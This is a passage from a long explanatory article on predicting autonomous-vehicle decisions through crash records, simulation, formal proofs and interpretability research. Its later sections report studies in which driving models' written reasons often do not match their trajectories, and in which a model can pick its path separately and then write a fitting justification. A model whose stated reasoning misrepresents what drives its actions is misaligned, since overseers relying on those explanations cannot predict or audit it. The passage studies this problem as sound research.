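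The designers had not foreseen the situation either. The Quinn Emanuel report quotes Cruise staff who called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Cruise later estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury from this fault could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of such collisions over the roughly 5 million miles Cruise had driven was at most 0.5. Over 200 million miles, the distance Waymo's fleet had driven by August 2026, it would be between 2 and 20.

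Koopman argues that after hitting an unidentified object, the car should have waited for a person to look. Remote staff had a video and sound connection within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. But a stationary car blocks the road, and Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped in traffic and got in the way of emergency services. Engineers who write a rule to move the car promptly accept some risk to a person who may be underneath in order to clear the lane for everyone else, even if they don't think of the rule as a trade-off between people.

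Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed the rules for how its cars respond to a collision. It said the car would have stayed still with the update. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the state's motor vehicle department accused the company of not disclosing the dragging at their first meeting.

### The dispute over pure end-to-end systems

Waymo considers a separate check essential. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president for onboard software, says that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car cannot undo the consequences by trying again. He says Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands, and found that they did not meet its safety bar "at the scale that we operate".

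Waymo adds that it is hard to understand how such a system reaches a decision. Its post contains no test results comparing the two designs. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo because of its long head start, and that Waymo's experience makes its argument more credible but does not prove it.

Tesla and Wayve object that fixed interfaces between components lose information, and that systems with such interfaces improve less with more data and computing power. A list of objects would poorly describe Wayve's example of a pedestrian with a bicycle or Tesla's example of chickens and geese.

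This objection is strongest against the classical chain of programs, in which the planner receives only the list. In Waymo's network, the planner also receives learned numerical descriptions, so it can use details the list leaves out. Waymo shares some of its rivals' reasoning, since it now prefers a few large models to many small ones and wants data, not "brittle human priors", to determine what is relevant.

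The loss of information can still affect the check. If the network crosses the centre line because of something not on the list, a layer that relies on the list may classify the manoeuvre only as illegal and reject it. A more capable layer would make fewer such mistakes, which may be one reason Waymo uses AI in its own layer. But the more the layer depends on learning, the harder it is to state in advance what it will reject.

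Other companies also use a mixture. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) argues for a structured design between separate modules and pure end-to-end learning. Mobileye classes itself and Waymo as compound systems and Tesla as end-to-end. Each company sells or develops the design it recommends.

Better evidence would come from running the same network with and without its validation layer and comparing the crashes. A record of rejected plans would also help if it showed how many would have ended in a collision and how many were harmless. In the street emergency, such a record would also show whether the network or the fallback had selected the path that hit the pedestrian.

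## Forecasting choices by road records and simulation

An observer who cannot read a policy's choice from its weights can still study its behavior, using records of how cars have behaved in real traffic and simulations of scenes that may not occur on the road for years.

### How much a clean record proves

A record without a single bad event limits how common that event can be. Suppose the event has probability p in each trial. The chance of N trials without one is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when pN = ln 20 ≈ 3. After N trials without the event, an observer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

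p < 3 / N, approximately

If a car has met 1,000 emergencies and never swerved, it probably swerves in fewer than 0.3 per cent of such emergencies. Comparing death rates takes a much longer record, because American traffic kills only roughly one person per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher.

Detecting a modest improvement takes far more driving. A 2016 paper from the research organisation RAND, whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, estimated that demonstrating reliability takes hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, points out that aerospace researchers had published on the problem almost 25 years before RAND.

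Choices in dilemmas are harder to count than crashes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a forced-harm dilemma occurs once in 10 million miles. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which would include about 27 such dilemmas. If the cars swerved in half of them, the 95 per cent margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 27) ≈ 0.19

The true rate could be anywhere from 31 to 69 per cent. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 percentage points would take 384 dilemmas, or about 3.8 billion miles of driving.

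The 27 cases would also differ from one another. Splitting them to get separate rates for clear and half-hidden oncoming lanes might leave 13 or 14 cases of each, and each rate would have a margin of about 27 points. The cars' software also changed over the period, although the calculation assumes it stayed the same.

### What Waymo's record contains

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. It adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive most and raises the injury figures to account for unreported crashes.

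| Crashes up to June 2026 | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury crashes with a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Injury crashes with a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |
| Head-on crashes between vehicles in which an airbag opened | 13 | 9 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the difference in head-on crashes is not. Waymo concedes that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study in which Waymo's cars also crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles.

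This is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people, and it supports a rough forecast of how often they will injure someone. Based on seven pedestrian crashes, the 95 per cent range for the underlying rate is one per 96 million miles to one per 19 million.

We can infer almost nothing about choices from the counts. They include crashes regardless of fault, and a car that brakes and hits a pedestrian counts as one crash whether the next lane was empty or full of cyclists. The table leaves out any dilemma that ended without an injury or an opened airbag. We also can't tell from it which vehicle had crossed the line in the nine head-on crashes.

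### A collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, then crossed quickly between that car and the tall SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, and she had minor injuries.

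Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her and that, by the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Braking from 17 to 6 mph removes 88 per cent of a car's kinetic energy, compared with 32 per cent for braking from 17 to 14 mph.

Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's model starts only once the child is visible. A careful driver would have slowed earlier, because children often appear from between cars when parents are dropping them off. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and is examining whether the car was cautious enough. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who heads a robotics centre at George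 Mason University, asks Waymo to release video showing what the girl was doing before she emerged.

A rough calculation supports Koopman, though the preliminary account gives no distances. If the car reacted and braked like the one in the street example, it had about 4.7 m between the girl's appearance and the impact. At 15 mph the same car would stop in 4.1 m, so driving 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision.

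The case therefore provides more evidence about the car's speed before the emergency than about its choice during it. Someone who had predicted hard braking would have been right, but would still not know whether the car would have swerved if the opposite lane had been empty.

### Replayed traffic and traffic that reacts

Simulation can supply the missing emergencies if the simulated traffic responds to the car. An open-loop test gives the policy a recorded scene and compares its plan with the recorded driver's path, or scores the plan for collisions. The plan doesn't affect the traffic or what the policy sees next. In closed-loop simulation, the car moves as the policy directs, the surrounding traffic reacts, and the policy must respond to the result.

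If the recorded driver in the street example braked and the policy swerves, an open-loop test can measure the distance between the two paths, but it cannot show whether the motorcyclist would have braked or whether the policy would have straightened the car in time.

Closed-loop simulation is slower, because each step depends on the one before, and simulators usually calculate at least ten steps for every simulated second. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, developed a cheaper compromise. They first score a four-second plan from a real recorded scene. They then score the policy again from nearby positions, up to 2 m to either side of the recorded driver's path and at intervals of 5 m along it. Software renders the camera images for these positions beforehand. A position xᵢ counts for more if it is close to x̂, the point where the policy's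 first plan ended:

wᵢ = exp( −‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / 2σ² )

σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The final score is the first score multiplied by the weighted average of the others, so a policy that drifts must recover to score well.

Cao and colleagues compared their scores with closed-loop results for 83 planners. The scores accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in those results (R² = 0.8), compared with 70 per cent for the best open-loop method. Their method needed a sixth as many interactions with the simulator as closed-loop testing. Distance from the human driver's path, the traditional open-loop measure, was almost unrelated to the closed-loop results.

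The comparison is a limited guide to emergencies. It measures agreement with another simulator, whose pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. Cao and colleagues also discard starting positions in which the car has already hit something, left the road or entered the wrong lane, which excludes a car halfway through a swerve into oncoming traffic.

A policy may also score well because it is tested in places where it was trained. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares the usual division of a driving dataset, in which some test scenes are on streets that also appear in the training data, with a stricter one that keeps training and test places separate. With the usual division, the network DiffusionDrive scored 6.0 points higher and another network, LTF, scored 3.8 points higher. At places without a training drive, DiffusionDrive scored only 0.7 points higher with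 the usual division than with the stricter one, and LTF scored slightly lower.

### Searching for rare failures

Random simulation spends most of its time on uneventful driving. If a certain collision happens in one scene in a million, engineers need about 100 million random scenes to see it 100 times, which gives its rate to within about 10 per cent. They can save most of that effort by deliberately generating dangerous scenes and correcting for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. The estimated rate is then

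(1/n) Σ Fᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

- n is the number of simulated scenes.
- Fᵢ is 1 if scene xᵢ ends in a collision and 0 if it does not.
- p(xᵢ) is the probability of the scene on real roads.
- q(xᵢ) is its probability in the simulator.

If the engineers make the dangerous scenes 100,000 times as common as they really are, the collision happens in one scene in ten. Simulating 1,000 scenes then produces about 100 collisions, each of which counts as 1/100,000 of a collision in the estimate. The estimate is accurate only if the engineers know p. If motorcyclists ride behind parked vans twice as often as the engineers assume, the true rate is twice their estimate.

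Other methods search directly for failures, for example by adjusting the movements of simulated road users until the policy crashes. They can find a fault quickly, but the resulting crashes do not show how often the policy crashes or where its behaviour changes.

*Fail2Drive* (2026) takes a simpler approach, testing policies on pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. One route in each pair contains a familiar kind of scenario, and the other changes it into one the policies were not trained on. The success rate of leading policies fell by an average of 22.8 per cent on the unfamiliar routes. This drop is a reason not to forecast behaviour in unfamiliar scenes from results in familiar ones, though it does not identify the point at which a policy's choice changes.

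### Mapping where a choice flips

Testers can find that point by changing one factor in small steps and keeping everything else the same. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) did this in *Beyond Infraction Scores* with six learned driving systems and one hand-written expert program in CARLA. In one test, two parked cars narrowed the road from 3.64 m to nothing in 12 steps. The test car was 1.84 m wide, and the team counted any gap below 2.30 m as blocked.

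For each gap width, the researchers estimated how often a system attempted the gap and how often it got through without touching anything. The system TFv6 switched from stopping to going at a width of about 2.8 m, and began getting through without contact at almost the same width. BridgeDrive attempted every gap, even the closed one, and once pushed a parked car 55 m.

TFv6 and BridgeDrive had similar averages over all widths, 64.3 and 62.7, on CARLA's usual driving score, which multiplies progress along the route by penalties for infractions. On the blocked widths, a higher score was a misleading sign of caution, because SimLingo, which never stopped, scored 52.2, while the systems that always stopped scored between 37.8 and 40.6.

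The same method could map the choice in the street emergency:

1. Keep the car at 50 km/h and the pedestrian 12 m ahead.
2. Vary only x, the length of oncoming lane that the car can see past the van.
3. Run each length 20 times with slightly different light and positions, and record whether the car swerves.
4. Fit the curve P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*))), where β sets how sharply the choice changes and x* is the flip point.

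The results might look like this.

| Visible length of oncoming lane | Swerves in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 0 |
| 40 m | 1 |
| 60 m | 6 |
| 80 m | 15 |
| 100 m | 20 |

In these invented results, the flip point is at about 69 m of visible lane. Near that length, the swerve rate from 20 runs has a margin of error of 22 percentage points, which corresponds to roughly 10 m of visible lane. More runs at 65, 70 and 75 m would locate the flip point better than more runs at 20 m, where the policy's choice is already clear.

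The testers should then repeat the series with a cardboard box in place of the pedestrian, and again with nothing there. If the flip point stays the same for the box, the car is not swerving because the pedestrian is a person. Bulat and colleagues ran a similar test with 14 roadside objects, each sticking out 0.5 m into the lane. TFv6 passed 12 of them cleanly in every run, but did not pass a vending machine in two of three runs and did the same with a plastic chair. Three runs per object are too few to measure a preference, but the results suggest that TFv6 reacts to more than the space available.

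It also helps to record separately what a car attempts and whether it succeeds, because it may try to swerve and fail. Gerstenecker and colleagues moved their planner closer and closer to roadworks. At moderate distances it planned a good path around them, but when it was too close it did not steer more sharply, and the path ran into them. The demonstrations had contained nearly identical lane changes. When the researchers moved the roadworks into the opposite lane, the planner still steered as if they blocked its own.

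A flip point found in one scene may not hold in another. SimLingo got through a narrower gap than any other system when the obstacles were street barriers and a vending machine, but needed the widest gap when they were parked cars. Systems that reliably stopped at a blocked gap also turned left in front of oncoming traffic. In the 29 cases where the gap in traffic was too short, the expert program waited 13 times, TFv6 six times, BridgeDrive three times and the other learned systems never.

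Testing every combination of factors becomes impractical. Five factors with ten settings each give 100,000 combinations, or two million runs at 20 runs per combination. Changing one factor at a time takes only 1,000 runs but misses effects that depend on two factors together, such as a wet road and a child.

Simulators add their own errors. Bulat and colleagues ran the same scene five times with the same random seed, and the driving score was 53.7 in some runs and 32.2 in others. The runs matched exactly up to a collision and then diverged, so in that scene the car made the same choice each time, with different consequences. Seven of the 23 objects they considered for the roadside test passed every check beforehand but then tipped over, rolled away or sank through the simulated road. Simulators that rebuild real streets from camera recordings look more realistic, but Bulat and colleagues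 found them too resource-intensive for so many runs.

The team could measure whether stopping was correct at a gap between parked cars. In a forced-harm dilemma, the same test can find the point at which a policy's choice changes, but it can't show whether that point is right, because there is no agreed correct answer.

### Networks that score alike and choose differently

A map of flip points applies to only one version of one network. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two training runs on the same data produce different networks. Both may do equally well on every test and still behave differently in situations the tests don't cover. Researchers call this underspecification, because the data and tests do not determine a single behaviour.

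*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) made the idea widely known. It recommends writing a contract that states what a network should do, then running stress tests, which use specially designed inputs to try to make the network violate it. Ordinary tests draw their examples from the same source as the training data, so they rarely include the inputs that matter here.

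Average scores hide the problem because rare scenes barely affect them. If the street emergency makes up one in 100,000 test scenes, raising the score for that choice from zero to full marks adds only 0.001 points to an average out of 100. In *CLOVER* (2026), three training runs of a driving network gave benchmark scores that differed by less than 0.1 points, the precision researchers usually report. That makes the score trustworthy, but it isn't evidence that the three networks would make the same choice between the pedestrian and the motorcyclist.

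Measures of rarer events vary more. *PRISM* (2026) found so much variation in collision rates between training runs that it compared models mainly by their distance from the human driver's path, which varies less but is a poor guide to danger. It criticizes papers for usually reporting one result without explaining how they selected it. *MOVER* (2026) counted 29, 31, 23 and 18 collisions for four related models, each checked 15,357 times, and considers even those differences statistically unresolved.

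Bulat and colleagues come closest to showing the effect on a choice. They tested three saved versions of PlanT 2.0, the planner that Gerstenecker and colleagues built. The versions' average driving scores were 72.6, 70.4 and 71.4. One version stopped at blocked gaps in three of 12 runs, and the other two never stopped. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few stops.

Retraining can change behaviour in the same way, and Bulat and colleagues found a clearer example in a warehouse robot. The original network stopped at blocked gaps in one of three kinds of aisle. Two retrained versions passed more of the open gaps without contact, but neither stopped at blocked gaps any more. A developer who tested only open gaps would have released a retrained version as an improvement.

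Retraining may also fail to correct the behavior it targets. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the corrected software. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

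The behaviour persisted after the remedy, but the number of incidents alone does not prove that the remedy was useless, since a growing fleet meets more buses. Koopman speculates in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that end-to-end training makes such faults hard to correct, because engineers have to work out which examples will remove them. Stopping for a school bus is a written rule that cars can practise every school day, so a choice that hardly ever occurs should be even harder to correct by adding examples.

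A developer could reduce the risk by repeating the same set of flip-point tests before every software release, although the tests would detect changes only in the choices they cover. If x* moved from 69 m to 45 m, the engineers would know that retraining had made the car more likely to swerve, even if nobody had intended it.

### What a proof can cover

In formal verification, an engineer defines a set of inputs and a property, and a program tries to prove, without sampling, that the property holds for every input in the set. For example, the program might try to prove that braking scores higher than swerving for every image that differs from a recorded scene by at most a small amount in each pixel.

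Suppose braking leads swerving in a tiny network by

gap = 0.85 + 2 × max(0, a) − 3 × max(0, b)

where a and b are values inside the network that depend on the image. The function max(0, ·) is a common building block of neural networks, and each one acts as a switch that is off for negative values. If a and b both stay between −0.2 and 0.2 for every image in the set, the gap is at least 0.85 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.25. The car therefore brakes for all of them, including images that nobody has ever tested.

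If the range widens to ±0.3, the same calculation gives a minimum of −0.05 and the proof fails, but the car may still be certain to brake. If a and b are always equal, for example, the gap never falls below 0.55. To discover that, the program has to examine how the switches depend on each other, and n switches have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off.

This growth limits the size of network for which exact proofs are practical. A 2017 demonstration verified properties of small networks for preventing aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 switches. Those switches have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, so the program had to rule out most of them without examining each one. Looser methods can handle much larger image networks, but mainly for very small changes to an image. A driving network may have millions of inputs and billions of weights, which makes exact proofs about whole families of street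 scenes impractical.

Besides the network's size, another difficulty is specifying which images a proof should cover. Moving a van by half a metre changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, so a proof about tiny pixel changes would not cover it, and nobody can write down the set of all images in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. Engineers can more easily prove properties of the hand-written code around the network, as they have for safe following distances. A proof that the car brakes whenever its validation layer rejects every plan would establish what the car does in many dilemmas, as long as the layer's inputs were correct.

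### Whether testing is enough

Koopman objects to relying on tests mainly because the world has too many kinds of rare event for tests to sample them all. He compares severe crashes to a lottery jackpot, which a sample of a million tickets would probably miss. Many rare cases are also unusual combinations of ordinary things. A car should stop and then go at a stop sign on a fixed post, even if someone is leaning on it, but if a road worker is holding the sign, the car must wait until the worker turns it round. A car could do well in separate tests of signs and pedestrians that don't cover this difference.

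In *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026), Koopman calls the idea that testing produces safety a "big misunderstanding". He wants developers to use safety engineering, which means looking for hazards in advance and building in protection against them.

Cummings puts more faith in tests but thinks companies do too few. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* presents her view that driving software moves human error from the road to the programming, where it can be hidden. She considers testing, mostly in the real world, the key to finding such errors, and expects companies to cut corners without stronger regulation. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, she adds that end-to-end learning makes for great demonstrations but may fail when a scene departs from familiar patterns. She thinks companies should be able to support claims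 about what their cars can do with test results.

In the same article, Koopman says that a robotaxi that switches to end-to-end learning is "a completely different vehicle", so he finds it suspect to claim that its earlier safety record still applies. His objection may be too strict for a small update, but the 271 million miles come from several generations of software. The Santa Monica car ran the fifth generation of Waymo's software.

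Waymo replies that it relies on more than one kind of test. It uses closed-loop simulation to look for rare events before its cars encounter them, and a separate AI system, the Critic, looks for bad driving on the road and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Human experts then review the evidence before a release. The company agrees with Cummings about real-world driving, saying that there is "no substitute" for driving without a person in the car, since simulation and human supervision can mask the difficulty of unfamiliar situations.

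The low injury rates suggest that these methods catch many problems. The rates meet Cummings's demand for results better than they address Koopman's concerns, because a car with a low average injury rate can still have a serious fault in a rare kind of scene. Waymo built the simulator, the Critic and the car, so all three may share a blind spot. Koopman thinks robotaxis depend on remote staff in unusual situations, but those staff may need tens of seconds to understand what is happening, and in the street emergency the car reaches the pedestrian in about one second.

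## Forecasting choices from stated reasoning and internal features

Flip-point tests show where a car's choice changes, but testers have to repeat them for every new kind of scene. An explanation of the choice would save some of that work. If testers knew that a car brakes because a van hides the oncoming lane, they could predict that it would swerve if the van were gone and the lane were empty. Researchers look for such explanations in the sentences that some driving models write about their own manoeuvres and in the activity inside the network.

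### A sentence before the trajectory

A vision-language-action model generates a short text about the scene and then a trajectory. Language has a bigger role here than in Waymo's system, where a language model helps the planner interpret unusual scenes. In Alpamayo-1.5, as NVIDIA describes it, a language model with 8.2 billion parameters reads the camera images and writes a reason, such as "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones". A second network, the action expert, then produces a position for the car at each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds.

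The action expert works from the language model's internal numbers, which carry information about the images as well as the sentence. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the process as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

where o is what the model observes, z is the text and a is the trajectory. Because o also appears in the last term, the model can plan directly from the images and ignore its own sentence.

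NVIDIA's *LLM Info* presents the written reasons as a way to make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable". Regulators and courts will want to know why a car acted as it did, and a car should be easier to certify if it produces a written justification for a swerve. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* calls this "as much a regulatory strategy as a technical one".

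A stated reason can support a forecast in this way only if the trajectory depends on what the text means and the stated reason is the real cause of the manoeuvre. Suppose a model in the street emergency writes that it will brake because the van hides the oncoming lane. The first condition fails if the car would have braked whatever the text said. The second fails if the car still brakes when the van is gone and the lane is visibly empty.

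Nobody could read the sentence during the emergency, so it is mainly useful to testers who collect thousands of such sentences beforehand. Writing it also takes time, and if that delayed braking by another 0.2 seconds, the car would hit the pedestrian at 34 km/h instead of 24. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) treats this delay as a design constraint. The company describes the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres, so a car on the road may use a smaller network, and findings about the teacher may not apply to that network.

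### Editing the sentence

In October 2026, a team at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested the first condition on four published models: Alpamayo-1.5, its predecessor Alpamayo 1, AutoVLA and ORION (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*). They let each model write its reason, edited the text, and had the model plan again from the same images.

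Some edits changed the meaning. For example, the team turned a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right, or replaced a stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path was clear. Other edits deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. Since any change of wording can shift a trajectory slightly, the team subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

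D is the average distance between two trajectories. For comparison, the team also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.639 m | 0.475 m | 3.28 m |
| Alpamayo 1 | 0.219 m | 0.483 m | 0.070 m | 3.24 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 m | 0.261 m | 0.112 m | 2.58 m |
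| ORION (different scenes) | 0.178 m | −0.018 m | 0.022 m | 2.41 m |

Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to changes in meaning, but even the strongest edit to its text moved the trajectory 19.46 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Changing the decision in ORION's text had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

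Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's sentence moved the path only 5 mm more than paraphrasing it did. The model can evidently plan much the same path without the sentence, although a contradictory sentence shifts the path. The standard of comparison is also modest for this model, because Cercola and colleagues found that its planned movement along the road depends far more on the car's past motion than on the cameras.

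Resisting false text may be good for safety, because a car with a pedestrian in view should stop even if its text wrongly describes the path as clear. But the more a model relies on its cameras when they conflict with its text, the less an observer can predict from the text alone. The figures are also averages, so 0.64 m could come from a moderate shift in every scene or from a complete reversal in a few.

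### Erasing the stated cause

To test the second condition, Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in a model's stated reason, such as a stopped truck. They used image-editing software to fill the gap with plausible background and remove the object's shadows and reflections. The models then generated a new reason and a new trajectory.

None of the new reasons treated the erased object as still present, which is encouraging, but a model that only describes the picture would also pass this test. The trajectory has to respond too, and it did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason for nudging right was a truck on the left. After the team erased the truck, the text changed to a nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed almost the same. The team gives examples of such mismatches but does not report how often they occur.

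In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) looked only at the trajectory. They erased one object at a time from 210 street scenes and measured how far Alpamayo 1's average path moved. Erasing a bus moved it by 0.66 m on average, a traffic light by 0.48 m, a person by 0.46 m and a car by 0.35 m. Erasing red lights moved it more than erasing green ones (0.76 m against 0.23 m).

These averages are plausible, but the results for single objects were unstable. Alpamayo generates its trajectories partly at random, so the team ran everything three times. Only about 40 per cent of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed in the top three across runs. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. The model also received only a single still image from the front camera, with the other cameras blank, which may have made it less stable than usual. A tester could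 use these results to forecast that red lights generally matter more than parked cars, but not to identify what determined the path in a particular scene.

### Left, right and the bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with unedited trajectories. For every scene in which the text committed the car to the left or right, they checked which side the path ended on.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
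|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo 1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Alpamayo-1.5 did no better than a coin toss, which would produce 71 or fewer matches about once in six tries. The measure may exaggerate the mismatch, though. The model plans in coordinates based on the car's present position and heading, so a bend in the road also moves the end of the path sideways. On a bend of radius R, the path shifts sideways by about x² / 2R after a distance x. At 50 km/h the car covers 89 m in 6.4 seconds, so a gentle bend with a radius of 1 km shifts the end of its path by 4 m. A car that nudges half a metre to the right on such a bend to the left would count as having gone left. Even a bend with a radius of nearly 8 km, which most drivers would take for a straight road, would cancel the nudge.

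Bends alone probably do not explain the whole result. They should affect "left" and "right" scenes about equally, so if nudges of half a metre lasted to the end of the path, the two groups should still end about 1 m apart. The gap was 1 cm, though in a sample of this size a few strong bends could hide a real difference. The nudges may also have ended early. A car that moves over for some cones and returns to the middle of its lane within six seconds has done what the text described, but the end of its path would not show it.

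AutoVLA's result may partly reflect a different kind of statement. The model receives a driving instruction as input, and a gap of 7 m suggests that many of its statements concerned turns at junctions, which are hard to confuse with a bend in the road. A fairer comparison would separate turns from nudges and measure each nudge from the middle of the lane as the car passes the obstacle. This might raise Alpamayo's score considerably, but it would not change the results of editing the text, which compared two paths on the same road.

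AutoVLA's text forecasts its direction well, even though changing the meaning of that text hardly changes its path. This is probably because the text and the path both depend on the same instruction and images. In a scene unlike the training data, the text may no longer match the path, and an observer would have no warning that the forecast was unreliable.

### Reasons in rare scenes

Foutter and colleagues, at Stanford, NVIDIA and other institutions, tested a driving model on scenes closer to emergencies. They took 66 ordinary scenes from German roads and used an image generator to insert a sudden hazard, such as a fire, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. They used Gemini, Google's AI model, to assess whether the driving model's text and trajectory were proper responses to the hazard.

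Alpamayo-1.5's text responded in 16.9 per cent of cases and its trajectory in 15.4 per cent, but both responded for matching reasons in only 4.6 per cent. In a scene with a cyclist, the stated plan was to yield, but the trajectory had the car steer without slowing down. None of the models had trained on generated images, so Foutter and colleagues regard the scores as a rough indication of how reasoning holds up in unfamiliar conditions, not as a measure of driving skill.

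The mismatch may come from training. Developers often reward a model for a path close to the human driver's, which improves the path whether or not the text improves. Foutter and colleagues added a reward for consistency. Their critic, a network called Pinocchio, checks five links:

- from the scene to its description;
- from the description to the justification;
- from the justification to the stated manoeuvre;
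- from the stated manoeuvre to the trajectory;
- from the justification directly to the trajectory.

On ordinary German roads, all five links held in 61.4 per cent of cases with this reward and in 43.4 per cent with a reward for the path alone. The average distance from the human path rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 m. Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also judged the results, so the critic and the evaluation may share its errors, although it agreed with most human raters in 87 to 95 per cent of a sample. In the hazard scenes, the new model's text and trajectory both responded in 7.6 per cent of cases. This is 1.6 times Alpamayo's rate, but there were so few scenes that the difference is between about five successes and three.

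Foutter and colleagues also prove that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a stated reason to be faithful. If the checks are perfect, a model whose path results from its text will pass all of them, but so can a model that chooses its path separately and then writes a suitable justification.

A forecaster especially needs to know what would make the car act differently, but written reasons rarely include this. In *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), two AI models rated the explanations of 13 models from 0 to 2. Every model scored lowest on awareness of what would change the car's action, with an average of 0.54. The benchmark also separates objects that affect the car now, such as a green light, from objects that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian beside a crossing. A person standing next to a parked van belongs to the second group. The 13 models answered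 only 48.5 per cent of questions about that group correctly.

Models that answered more questions about causes correctly did not plan noticeably better paths. Across 13 models, the correlation between accuracy and trajectory error was −0.1, though that is too few models to rule out a moderate link. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9 per cent correctly, below the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing. Chembu and colleagues marked answers wrong if their software could not read them, so formatting may explain part of this result. When they gave the model contradictory reasons in one scene, its path did not change. The KAIST experiments covered hundreds of scenes and found some effect, so that scene is probably not typical.

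### Breaking a network's activity into features

If a policy's stated reasoning is an unreliable guide to its choices, researchers can examine the network itself. A driving network summarises a scene in a few hundred numbers, which are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated things, so the same number might rise for wet roads and for left turns.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of separate features. It looks for an approximation

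x ≈ D z

where x is the list of numbers from the driving network, D is a dictionary of patterns and z states how strongly each pattern is present. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the difference between x and D z as small as possible while allowing only a few entries of z to be above zero. For a car slowing down to turn left, x might come out as 0.8 times one pattern plus 0.5 times another. Researchers then look at the scenes in which each pattern is strongest. If the first is strong in left turns and the second in braking, they name the features accordingly.

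Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues applied this method at Purdue University in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (October 2026). They built a fairly simple driving network that receives one front camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It proposes 50 trajectories, estimates each one's distance from the human driver's path, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Their autoencoder describes the network's last internal summary with 384 features, at most 24 of which are active in any scene.

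The team grouped features that tended to be active together and found four clusters. One was active when the car drove slowly or stood still on a straight route, one on fast straight roads, one in left turns and one in right turns. They correctly identified the route instruction from the most active cluster in 98.3 per cent of 106,360 scenes.

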